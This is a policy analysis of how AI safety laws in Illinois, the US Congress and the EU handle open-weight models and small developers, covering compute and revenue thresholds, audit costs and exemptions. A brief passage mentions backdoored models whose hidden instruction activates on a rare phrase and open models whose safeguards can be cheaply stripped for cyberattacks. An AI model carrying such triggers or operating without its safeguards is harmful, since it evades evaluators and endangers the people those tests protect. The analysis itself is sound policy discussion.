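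A small developer's report might contain little about safety. The report must include the risk assessments that the developer carried out under its safety framework, but developers in the lowest tier do not need a framework. Such a developer could publish the weights of a frontier model with a report that covered the model's languages, its intended uses and the developer's contact details but did not assess catastrophic risk.

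Like the Illinois law, the bill is unclear about people who adapt someone else's model. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes an open model that was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, using another 10^22 operations at a cost of about $14,000. The bill counts compute from both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so the result is still a frontier model. But it defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained such a model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and the start-up itself used only a ten-thousandth of the threshold amount.

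The more natural reading is that the start-up is exempt. If a court disagreed, the start-up would have the reporting duties of the lowest tier, and the fines that come with them, but would not need an audit.

But the narrow reading leaves a gap. One company could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publish it, and an unrelated company could add 2 × 10^25. The finished model would be over the threshold, but neither company would have used enough computing to count as a frontier developer. The bill calls for regulations on what makes a modification substantial, but not on whose computing counts toward the threshold.

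An emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce suspending a frontier model would normally also cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions, as well as later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew about the order and acted with them. A hospital that had downloaded the model months earlier would probably not be bound. A website operator who kept offering the weights after learning of the order might be, and fines could reach $10 million a day. The order could therefore stop the official release without removing existing copies.

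### The EU's one-third rule and open-source exemption

The EU has a clearer test for adapted models. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. As a guide, the modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, a third is about 6.7 × 10^25, which would cost roughly $93 million at the rate used above. Hardly any start-up would reach that threshold. A company that did would have to document only its own changes, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

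The threshold can be much lower if the original developer keeps its training compute secret and whoever adapts the model cannot estimate it. In that case, the Commission uses a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk, which would cost about $4.6 million. For other general-purpose models it uses a third of 10^23, or about $46,000, which a small company could easily afford. Open-weight developers could spare their users this problem by publishing how much compute they used for training.

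Responsibility can also shift without any retraining. If a developer outside the EU clearly forbids use of its model there, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider. A start-up could then have to document a model it did not train. When a group develops a model together, its coordinator is usually the provider, but the Commission decides case by case. A website that only hosts the weights is not the provider.

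Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers of open-source models do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for businesses that build on the model, and they do not need a representative in the EU. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights, the model's architecture and information on its use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training content.

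Many open-weight companies will not qualify for the exemption, which excludes models with systemic risk and ends when the developer makes money from the model. PPC Land reports that making money includes charging for commercial use and collecting users' personal data, unless the data is collected strictly for security. A small company that gives its model to researchers and sells licences to businesses would lose the exemption, even though those sales might be its only way to pay for the next model. A large company with other income can more easily afford to give a model away.

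The Act has a separate exemption for finished AI products released under open-source licences. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls it surprisingly limited, because high-risk products still have to comply. Volunteers who released a free program for screening job applicants could therefore need the same conformity assessment as a company that sells similar software.

### How lawmakers have made room for open source

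California's legislators have already had to correct this kind of mismatch in a children's safety law. The Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 required operating system providers to ask for a user's age when setting up an account and pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do that, but volunteers who maintain a version of Linux may have no user accounts. The law also seemed to cover people who had contributed only a piece of code.

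Slater recounts that legislators revised the text after open-source groups objected. It now exempts anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets recipients copy, change and share it, and it applies only to complete consumer products, not to their components. Colorado took a similar approach.

SB 1000, a draft amendment to California's law on watermarking AI-generated content (SB 942), would have made AI developers revoke the licence of users who broke certain rules. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are permanent, and that other programmers are willing to build on open-source work for that reason. They proposed requiring developers only to tell users about good practice, since the law already covers companies that modify and deploy a model.

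Slater argues that each party's duties should match what it knows and controls, and he does not want a blanket exemption for open source. He also warns that getting duties assigned this way takes legal and technical expertise. A large company has lawyers who can read every draft, while a volunteer project may learn about a bill after it has passed.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software, divides responsibility in roughly this way. It mostly exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use count as "stewards". The Art of Service's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* lists their main duties as having a security policy, handling vulnerabilities and cooperating with regulators. Stewards may not put the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules, on the software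 they support (European Union, 2024). The manufacturer that builds the software into a product must check it, and can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide revenue, according to the law firm BCLP.

An AI law could copy this division. A company selling a medical chatbot would have to get it tested, while the volunteers who adapted the underlying model would only have to publish what they knew and respond to reports of faults. This would protect the volunteers, but a start-up selling the chatbot would have to pay for the testing. It would also do nothing about a criminal who downloads the model directly, because there would be no manufacturer to hold responsible.

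### Who pays for a volunteer project?

The Cyber Resilience Act also lets the European Commission set up voluntary security attestation for open-source projects. Suppose 200 manufacturers use the same free component and each spends ten hours checking it at €100 an hour, for a total of €200,000. If one shared examination costing €30,000 could replace most of that work, each manufacturer could contribute €200, which would pay for the examination and leave the project €10,000 for repairs. But each manufacturer can also wait for the others to pay, so the examination may never be funded.

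Open-source organisations disagree about attestation. Giacomoni (2026), in *ORC's Joint Statement*, presents the supporters' case that it could provide long-term funding and make projects more attractive to manufacturers. Neag, in *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance*, warns that asking the projects themselves for attestations could bring back the legal pressure and workload that legislators had deliberately removed. The OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, insists that participation must stay voluntary and not move legal risk onto the projects. Voluntary participation may be hard to guarantee, because if manufacturers come to prefer attested components, volunteers without an attestation will lose users. Vendors lose customers in much the same way when a voluntary seal becomes common.

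Governments could pay instead. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft Great American AI Act included grants to American developers of critical open-source software for security evaluations, repairs and maintenance. The draft would also have required AI companies to give those developers access to models that can find and fix security flaws. The FRONTIER Act, which came out of that draft, has no such grants.

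### Chinese models and the competition they bring

More than 270 organisations had signed the July letter by August 3. They argue that open models create competition among developers, cloud companies and chip makers, and let customers avoid depending on one supplier. They ask governments not to impose "premature restrictions". Nvidia and Microsoft led the campaign, according to Fortune (2026). Both would profit from it, because a company that runs its own model needs chips or a cloud service. The signatories' argument still fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, in which good alternatives limit what a leading company can gain.

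Many of those alternatives are Chinese. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of these models. The report found that the models were already widely used because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American ones (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Its examples of users are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Much of the use is hard to track because anyone can rename a model and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

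Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen made 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, evaluating those models systematically, and creating an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. A start-up can easily list the models it downloaded, but it may be unable to tell whether one of them is a renamed copy of a Chinese model.

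A ban would be harder on small contractors than on large ones. Suppose replacing a model takes four engineers three months, at $250,000 a year each. The replacement would cost $250,000, or 5 per cent of annual revenue for a contractor with sales of $5 million and 0.05 per cent for one with $500 million. The smaller contractor may then have to buy from a leading American developer because, as the chairmen found, the United States has no open-weight model that competes on both price and performance.

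They also want the country to build one. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the investigation considered whether American policy does enough to keep companies from having to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap Chinese ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that a bill that advanced in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. If good American open models are available before a ban takes effect, the leading developers will gain much less from the ban.

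Waiting also carries risks. Small rural phone companies were among the main American buyers of cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen fear the same will happen with AI, and that Chinese developers will raise prices once customers depend on them. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. But a company can often keep using the version it has downloaded, so it would be less exposed to a price rise than a customer renting access to a private model.

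A ban based on a model's origin also differs from certification, because a Chinese model could not qualify however well it performed in tests. Such a ban would be excessive if tests were reliable, but the chairmen warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how these models behave. An evaluator could easily overlook a hidden instruction that takes effect only after a rare phrase. That risk is a good reason for caution at a power station, but a weaker reason to stop a contractor from using a Chinese model to sort its invoices.

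### The case for stricter treatment

The best argument for stricter rules is that a developer can't recall a dangerous model once its weights are released. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model made by Zhipu, another Chinese developer, for a few thousand dollars of computing. In September 2026 an American frontier developer reported that this model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at about the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The American developer may have a commercial interest in the comparison, but the federal standards agency NIST also found Zhipu's model to be the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far.

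An honest auditor might therefore pass a private model and fail an open one with the same abilities, because only the private developer can screen its users and watch for misuse. This would favour companies that keep their weights private, which include most of the leaders, and cheaper audits would not help open developers. The disadvantage would come from a real difference in risk, so the market share these companies gained would be a downside of enforcing safety rather than a sign that someone had captured the auditor.

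The letter's signatories reply that defenders also need capable models, and that outsiders can find and repair weaknesses in an open model. This is fairly persuasive for software security, where a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and fix it first, but less so for biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than downloading a model.

The benefit of blocking an open model also depends on what is already available. Criminals can keep using Zhipu's model whatever American contractors do, so a ban on federal use would address spying and dependence but not criminal misuse. Blocking an American open model that was no more dangerous than Zhipu's would add little safety and would remove a competitor, but blocking the first open model that could help an untrained person make a pathogen could prevent a catastrophe.

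The most useful check would test the weights before release with their safeguards removed, as an attacker would use them. That would delay the release, which could cost a smaller lab more than the audit itself. Reviewing only models more capable than any already published would spare most small developers. In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary process in which developers might give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. EconoTimes notes that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

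The American audit laws may not cover open-weight models such as Kimi K3. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token, or fragment of text. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters at a time, so it would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Its developer, Moonshot, reported using about 15 trillion for an earlier model, Kimi K2. Unless later training added a great deal of computation, Kimi K3 is probably above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the American one. The revenue tests can also exempt an open-weight developer that earns little from a model it gives away.

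## Do size thresholds protect smaller developers?

Size thresholds protect developers that are far below them, because exempt firms pay no compliance costs. They protect growing firms near the threshold less well, and a badly chosen threshold can exempt a rich laboratory. The AI thresholds are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, so the best evidence comes from French labour law and American accounting rules.

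Representative Scott Franklin, who supports the FRONTIER Act, said that tying duties to AI spending would let smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape, according to Ripon Advance. That is probably true of the smallest firms. But in the market model described earlier, smaller rivals gained no customers when a fixed cost fell only on the famous firm.

### French firms with 49 employees

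A cost that grows with the firm has stronger effects. A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and send the Labour Ministry detailed information about its staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these duties from data on French firms between 1995 and 2007.

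The number of firms normally falls in a regular pattern as size increases, but in France unusually many firms have just under 50 employees and unusually few have just over 50. Larger firms are also scarcer than the pattern among small firms would predict, which suggests that the duties cost more with each extra worker. Garicano and colleagues calculated that the rules work like a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. For a firm with 50 workers who each cost €40,000 a year, that would be €46,000 a year.

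In their model, if wages can adjust freely, the profits of small firms rise by about 7 per cent and those of large firms fall by more than 1 per cent. Large firms hire fewer people, which pushes wages down, and small firms, which are exempt from the rules, benefit from the lower wages. Workers lose the most. When wages cannot fall freely, some workers lose their jobs instead, and the total loss rises from 1.3 to 3.4 per cent of national income.

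An AI audit would help small labs much less in this way, because its cost hardly changes when a leading lab hires another researcher. The leading labs would have no reason to hire fewer people, so researchers would not become cheaper for smaller labs to hire. The French case is better evidence that firms will stay small to avoid a rule.

### Staying below $75 million

American accounting law is a closer comparison. Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed companies to assess the internal controls that prevent errors and fraud in their accounts, and an outside auditor to check that assessment. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reports that in 2004, median audit fees were 1.14 per cent of revenue for companies worth up to $75 million that filed Section 404 reports, and 0.13 per cent for companies worth over $1 billion.

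The SEC let companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million delay compliance. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted these companies from the outside check, though their managers must still assess the controls.

This line let researchers compare similar companies with different duties. Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) found that compliance made companies report their earnings more cautiously, but also imposed real costs and on balance reduced the market value of small firms. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman's *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2008) cites an early version of Iliev's study in which small companies' audit fees doubled in their first year of compliance. The increase was partly due to a temporary shortage of auditors who understood the new rule. AI developers could face the same problem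 when the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

The costs lasted beyond the first year. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues compared companies with public floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015, and described the results on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. Companies that had to get the outside check paid about 50 per cent more in audit fees and had 25 per cent higher overheads. The extra costs shrank in 2009 and 2010, when companies seem to have paid less attention to their controls, and rose again after regulators pressed auditors to test more thoroughly. The researchers found no evidence that the check made accounts more reliable.

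GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) gives a lower estimate for recent years. In a sample of 98 companies, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year a company lost its exemption. They had risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, since some companies pay their auditor to start early. These early payments make the increase in the year the exemption ends look smaller, and the sample does not represent all listed companies.

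Gao and colleagues also asked whether companies stayed small on purpose. They examined 6,946 yearly records of companies worth up to $150 million, from before the Act and after the SEC's first postponement in 2003. They compared exempt companies with those already over the $75 million threshold. That threshold no longer mattered much to the larger companies, because they could become exempt only by falling to $25 million in both float and revenue for two years. After the postponement, exempt companies became about 8.5 percentage points more likely, relative to the larger companies, to be under $75 million a year later.

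The exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also published more bad news and reported lower earnings in the second quarter of their financial year. The SEC's test used the float on the last day of that quarter. Publishing bad news early mostly just changes when it comes out, but cancelling an investment can permanently weaken a company.

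Gao and colleagues do not conclude that the exemption did more harm than good. The Government Accountability Office cites other research in which relief from these rules helped young companies spend more on research and development. Both findings can be right, because a company far below the threshold can spend its savings on growth, while one just below it has a reason not to grow.

### When a developer reaches $500 million

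Suppose that passing $500 million in revenue costs an AI developer $5 million a year in audit fees and extra staff. The developer keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar of sales after paying for computing. To earn back the $5 million, it needs this much in extra sales:

$5 million ÷ 0.5 = $10 million

A developer with revenue between $500 million and $510 million would therefore make more profit by keeping its revenue at $500 million. A lab growing by 50 per cent a year passes through that range in about 18 days, so it would gain nothing by limiting its revenue. A lab growing by 2 per cent a year would take a full year and might turn down a contract to stay at the threshold. Most frontier developers hope to grow quickly, so the French pattern is less likely among them.

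Shifting revenue from one year to the next would be easier. Illinois uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer heading for $502 million could start a $5 million contract in January instead of December and put off the audit for a year. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would check total revenue over the previous 36 months, and would do so every month, so delaying a contract by a month would postpone the duty by only about a month.

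A developer has to prepare before it reaches a size threshold. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises companies approaching the thresholds to build their compliance systems well in advance. A newly covered developer has 90 days before its audit duty begins, and the law firm expects few auditors to have both the expertise and the independence that Illinois requires. Extending the 90 days to a year would give these developers time to find an auditor, and would add little risk if they had to report serious incidents in the meantime.

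Tiers make the jump in costs smaller. The table compares the single threshold with three tiers, in which total costs are $1 million a year for developers with revenue above $200 million, $2.5 million for those above $500 million and $5 million for those above $1 billion.

| Yearly revenue | Cost with one line | Cost with three steps |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million | None | None |
| $250 million | None | $1 million (0.40%) |
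| $510 million | $5 million (0.98%) | $2.5 million (0.49%) |
| $1.1 billion | $5 million (0.45%) | $5 million (0.45%) |

The steps halve the burden on a developer that has just passed $500 million, but a developer with $250 million now has to pay, which it would not under the single line. Growth still lowers profit across a total of $10 million in sales, made up of $2 million after the first step, $3 million after the second and $5 million after the third. Each of these ranges is small compared with the firm's revenue at that point, so a growing firm passes through it quickly.

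A gradual charge would nearly remove the reason to stay small. If a developer paid 1 per cent of its revenue above $500 million, up to a maximum of $5 million, each extra dollar of revenue would cost it at most a cent. Developers could pay this charge into a common fund, like the one described earlier, which would pay for the audits.

Too many tiers also cause confusion. The SEC now sorts listed companies into five partly overlapping categories, which determine each company's deadlines and exemptions.

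### Compute, revenue or spending?

Each possible trigger measures something different, and a developer can avoid each in a different way.

| Trigger | What it measures | Who may escape | How a firm could stay below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The scale of the model | A developer with very efficient methods | Stop training slightly early |
| Revenue | The ability to pay from sales | A well-funded lab with no product | Delay contracts |
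| Development spending | The resources behind the model | A lab that gets cheap computing from a partner | Move work to a partner or cut tests |

Compute is the trigger most closely related to a model's abilities, but a developer near the limit can avoid it by training slightly less. Suppose a company with $600 million in revenue plans a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations. If it stopped at 0.99 × 10^26, it would escape the $5 million duty and save about $8 million in computing at the earlier price, while its model would be only slightly weaker. It would also have to restrict later fine-tuning to stay below the limit. Leading developers train far above the limit, so they could not do this without falling behind.

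A revenue threshold is easier to check, and it exempts firms that would struggle to pay. But it also exempts Company C from the earlier example, which spent $4 billion over three years and sold nothing. A duty costing $5 million would be less than 0.4 per cent of its yearly spending, so the company doesn't need protection.

In 2020, according to GAO, the SEC added a revenue test to exempt companies such as biotechnology firms that develop products for years before selling any. Such an exemption is easier to defend for company accounts than for AI models. Faulty accounts mainly put investors at risk, and investors can see that the company has no sales. A dangerous AI model can harm people who never dealt with its developer, even before its first sale.

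A spending test alone would cover Company C, but the FRONTIER Act also requires a developer to meet the revenue test. Changing "and" to "or" would close the gap by requiring an audit if a developer met either test, as in Anthropic's June proposal. A $1 billion spending threshold would still exempt a lab that had raised a few hundred million dollars from investors.

The bill's definition of spending includes security and evaluation as well as training, so a developer that has spent $990 million over three years could trigger the audit by spending another $20 million on safety tests. Excluding security and evaluation from the total would prevent this, although developers might then label ordinary engineering as safety work.

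Both tests also depend on which companies count as one group. The bill adds up the revenue and spending of affiliates but defines an affiliate as a company controlled "through an intermediary". Read literally, that definition leaves out direct subsidiaries. This is presumably a drafting error, but a large company could exploit it by putting its model development in a direct subsidiary with no sales.

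### Small firms that are exempt only on paper

An exempt firm may still have to do some compliance work because the law covers its customers. In Illinois, auditors who review a large developer's internal controls also check how its contractors carry them out. A start-up that labels data or runs safety tests for OpenAI may therefore need to keep records that no law requires it to keep. If this takes one employee paid $150,000 a year, it would cost a start-up with $5 million in annual revenue 3 per cent of that revenue. American defence contractors similarly pass certification requirements on to their suppliers. Legislators could limit the problem by letting large developers ask contractors only for records of their work on frontier models.

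Exempt firms can also lose trust. GAO reports that investors may have less confidence in companies without an auditor's check, and cites several studies in which newly listed companies with lighter disclosure duties sold their shares at a larger discount. Since 2020, annual reports have included a box showing whether an auditor checked the company's controls, so an exempt company can choose to have the check and show investors that it did. Two staff members at credit-rating agencies said this would raise their confidence, but another said it might not change a rating.

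The evidence is mixed on whether exempt companies are less reliable. According to SEC figures for 2014 to 2016, about 2.5 per cent of small exempt companies and 2.7 per cent of medium-sized audited ones corrected a serious error in their accounts each year. The rate was 4 per cent among newly listed companies with a temporary exemption. A company's age may matter more than its size, which is a reason for caution about exempting a new lab just because it is small.

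### Thresholds that go out of date

A threshold fixed in dollars covers more firms as prices rise. At 3 per cent annual inflation, $500 million in 20 years will buy what $277 million buys today. The SEC's strictest category begins at a public float of $700 million. Commissioner Hester Peirce noted in a statement quoted by LexBlog that the number of companies in this category has nearly doubled since the SEC created it over 20 years ago.

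SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026) proposes to raise that line to $2 billion. A company would have to exceed it two years in a row, which would make temporary tricks less useful. It would also have at least five years after listing to prepare. Only companies in the top category would still need the outside check on their controls. They make up 19.2 per cent of listed companies but account for 93.5 per cent of the public float, so a high threshold can spare most firms and still cover most of the float.

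Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects that the proposal would turn what Congress designed as a temporary start for new companies into a permanent exemption for about 81 per cent of them. History partly supports this worry. The SEC first postponed the rule for small companies. Congress then made their exemption permanent and created another for young companies, and the SEC later added its revenue test. An AI exemption could grow in the same way, and would benefit the largest developers if it grew enough to cover them.

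Over time, a fixed compute threshold can come to cover small developers and miss capable models. If the price of computing halves every two years, the $140 million training run will cost $35 million in four years, and many more small developers will be able to afford one. If better methods also halve each year the computing needed for a given level of ability, a developer could match a model at today's threshold after three years with an eighth of the operations. Raising the threshold, the only change officials could make under the FRONTIER Act, would exempt the small developers but also exempt more of the capable models.

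### Lower fees, simpler documents and test environments

Under the EU AI Act, outside bodies that check high-risk products must charge small firms less, and these firms may submit simpler technical documents. Firms with fewer than ten employees can also run a simpler quality management system. In 2025 the European Commission proposed opening that option to all small and medium-sized firms and extending some of the other relief to companies with up to 750 employees.

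The lower fees will probably help least. The Commission expected an outside check to cost at most €7,500, so halving the fee would save at most €3,750, and most providers pay no such fee. The employee who runs the quality system costs about €62,000 a year at the wage in the 2021 study. A simpler system that needed only half of that person's time would save about €31,000 a year. Under the original Act, the ten-person start-up in the earlier comparison would be one employee too large to use the simpler system.

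The Act also requires EU countries to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test products under a regulator's supervision. Small firms have priority and normally pay nothing. A firm that follows the regulator's guidance in good faith will not be fined under the Act, though it remains liable for any harm it causes.

There is some evidence that sandboxes help start-ups in finance. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, found that start-ups raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering a British sandbox than firms that had not entered. They suggest that the regulator's involvement reassured investors and reduced uncertainty about the rules. The regulator chose which firms to admit, so some of the difference may reflect the quality of the firms it chose. A sandbox can also admit only a limited number of firms, and those left out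 could find it harder to attract investors.

Publicly funded testing could reach more small developers. Since 2023 the EU has helped fund test centres for AI in health care, farming, manufacturing and cities, where small companies can try out products at a reduced price. A government could offer exempt frontier developers the same safety tests it runs on the largest developers' models. At $500,000 each, testing 20 small developers would cost taxpayers $10 million a year. The tests would give those developers a result to show customers without making them pay for an audit, provided the government did not test the famous companies first. There is no good evidence yet on whether such programmes change market shares.

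### One audit for several governments

Separate audits in each jurisdiction would undo much of what a threshold achieves. If ten governments each required a $2 million audit, a developer would pay $20 million in total, which is 3.9 per cent of revenue for a developer with $510 million and 0.05 per cent for one with $40 billion. If the governments accepted one audit and nine local supplements at $100,000 each, the total would fall to $2.9 million, or 0.6 per cent of the smaller developer's revenue.

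Illinois has a limited version of this in its provision on equivalent federal rules, though Latham & Watkins explains that a state agency must first designate those rules. Audit reports under the Illinois Act and the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would have nearly the same contents. But a shared audit would have to check both whether a developer complied with the Act, as Illinois requires, and whether it followed its own framework, as the House bill would require.

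Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States all use the results of a single audit of a medical device manufacturer's quality system. When Canada made this audit compulsory in 2019, industry groups warned that small manufacturers selling only in Canada would pay more for an audit designed for five countries. Regulators responded by shortening it for small firms. A shared AI audit would also need a cheaper version for developers that sell in only one place.

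Research on trade also supports recognising audits from other jurisdictions. Chen and Mattoo (2008), in *Regionalism in Standards*, found that agreements between countries to recognise each other's product checks generally increased trade, while agreements on a single common standard could reduce exports from countries left outside. They measured trade between countries, not how small firms fared, but their results are still a reason to accept audits from any jurisdiction with adequate rules, because a small developer outside the main markets could then use an audit from its home jurisdiction.
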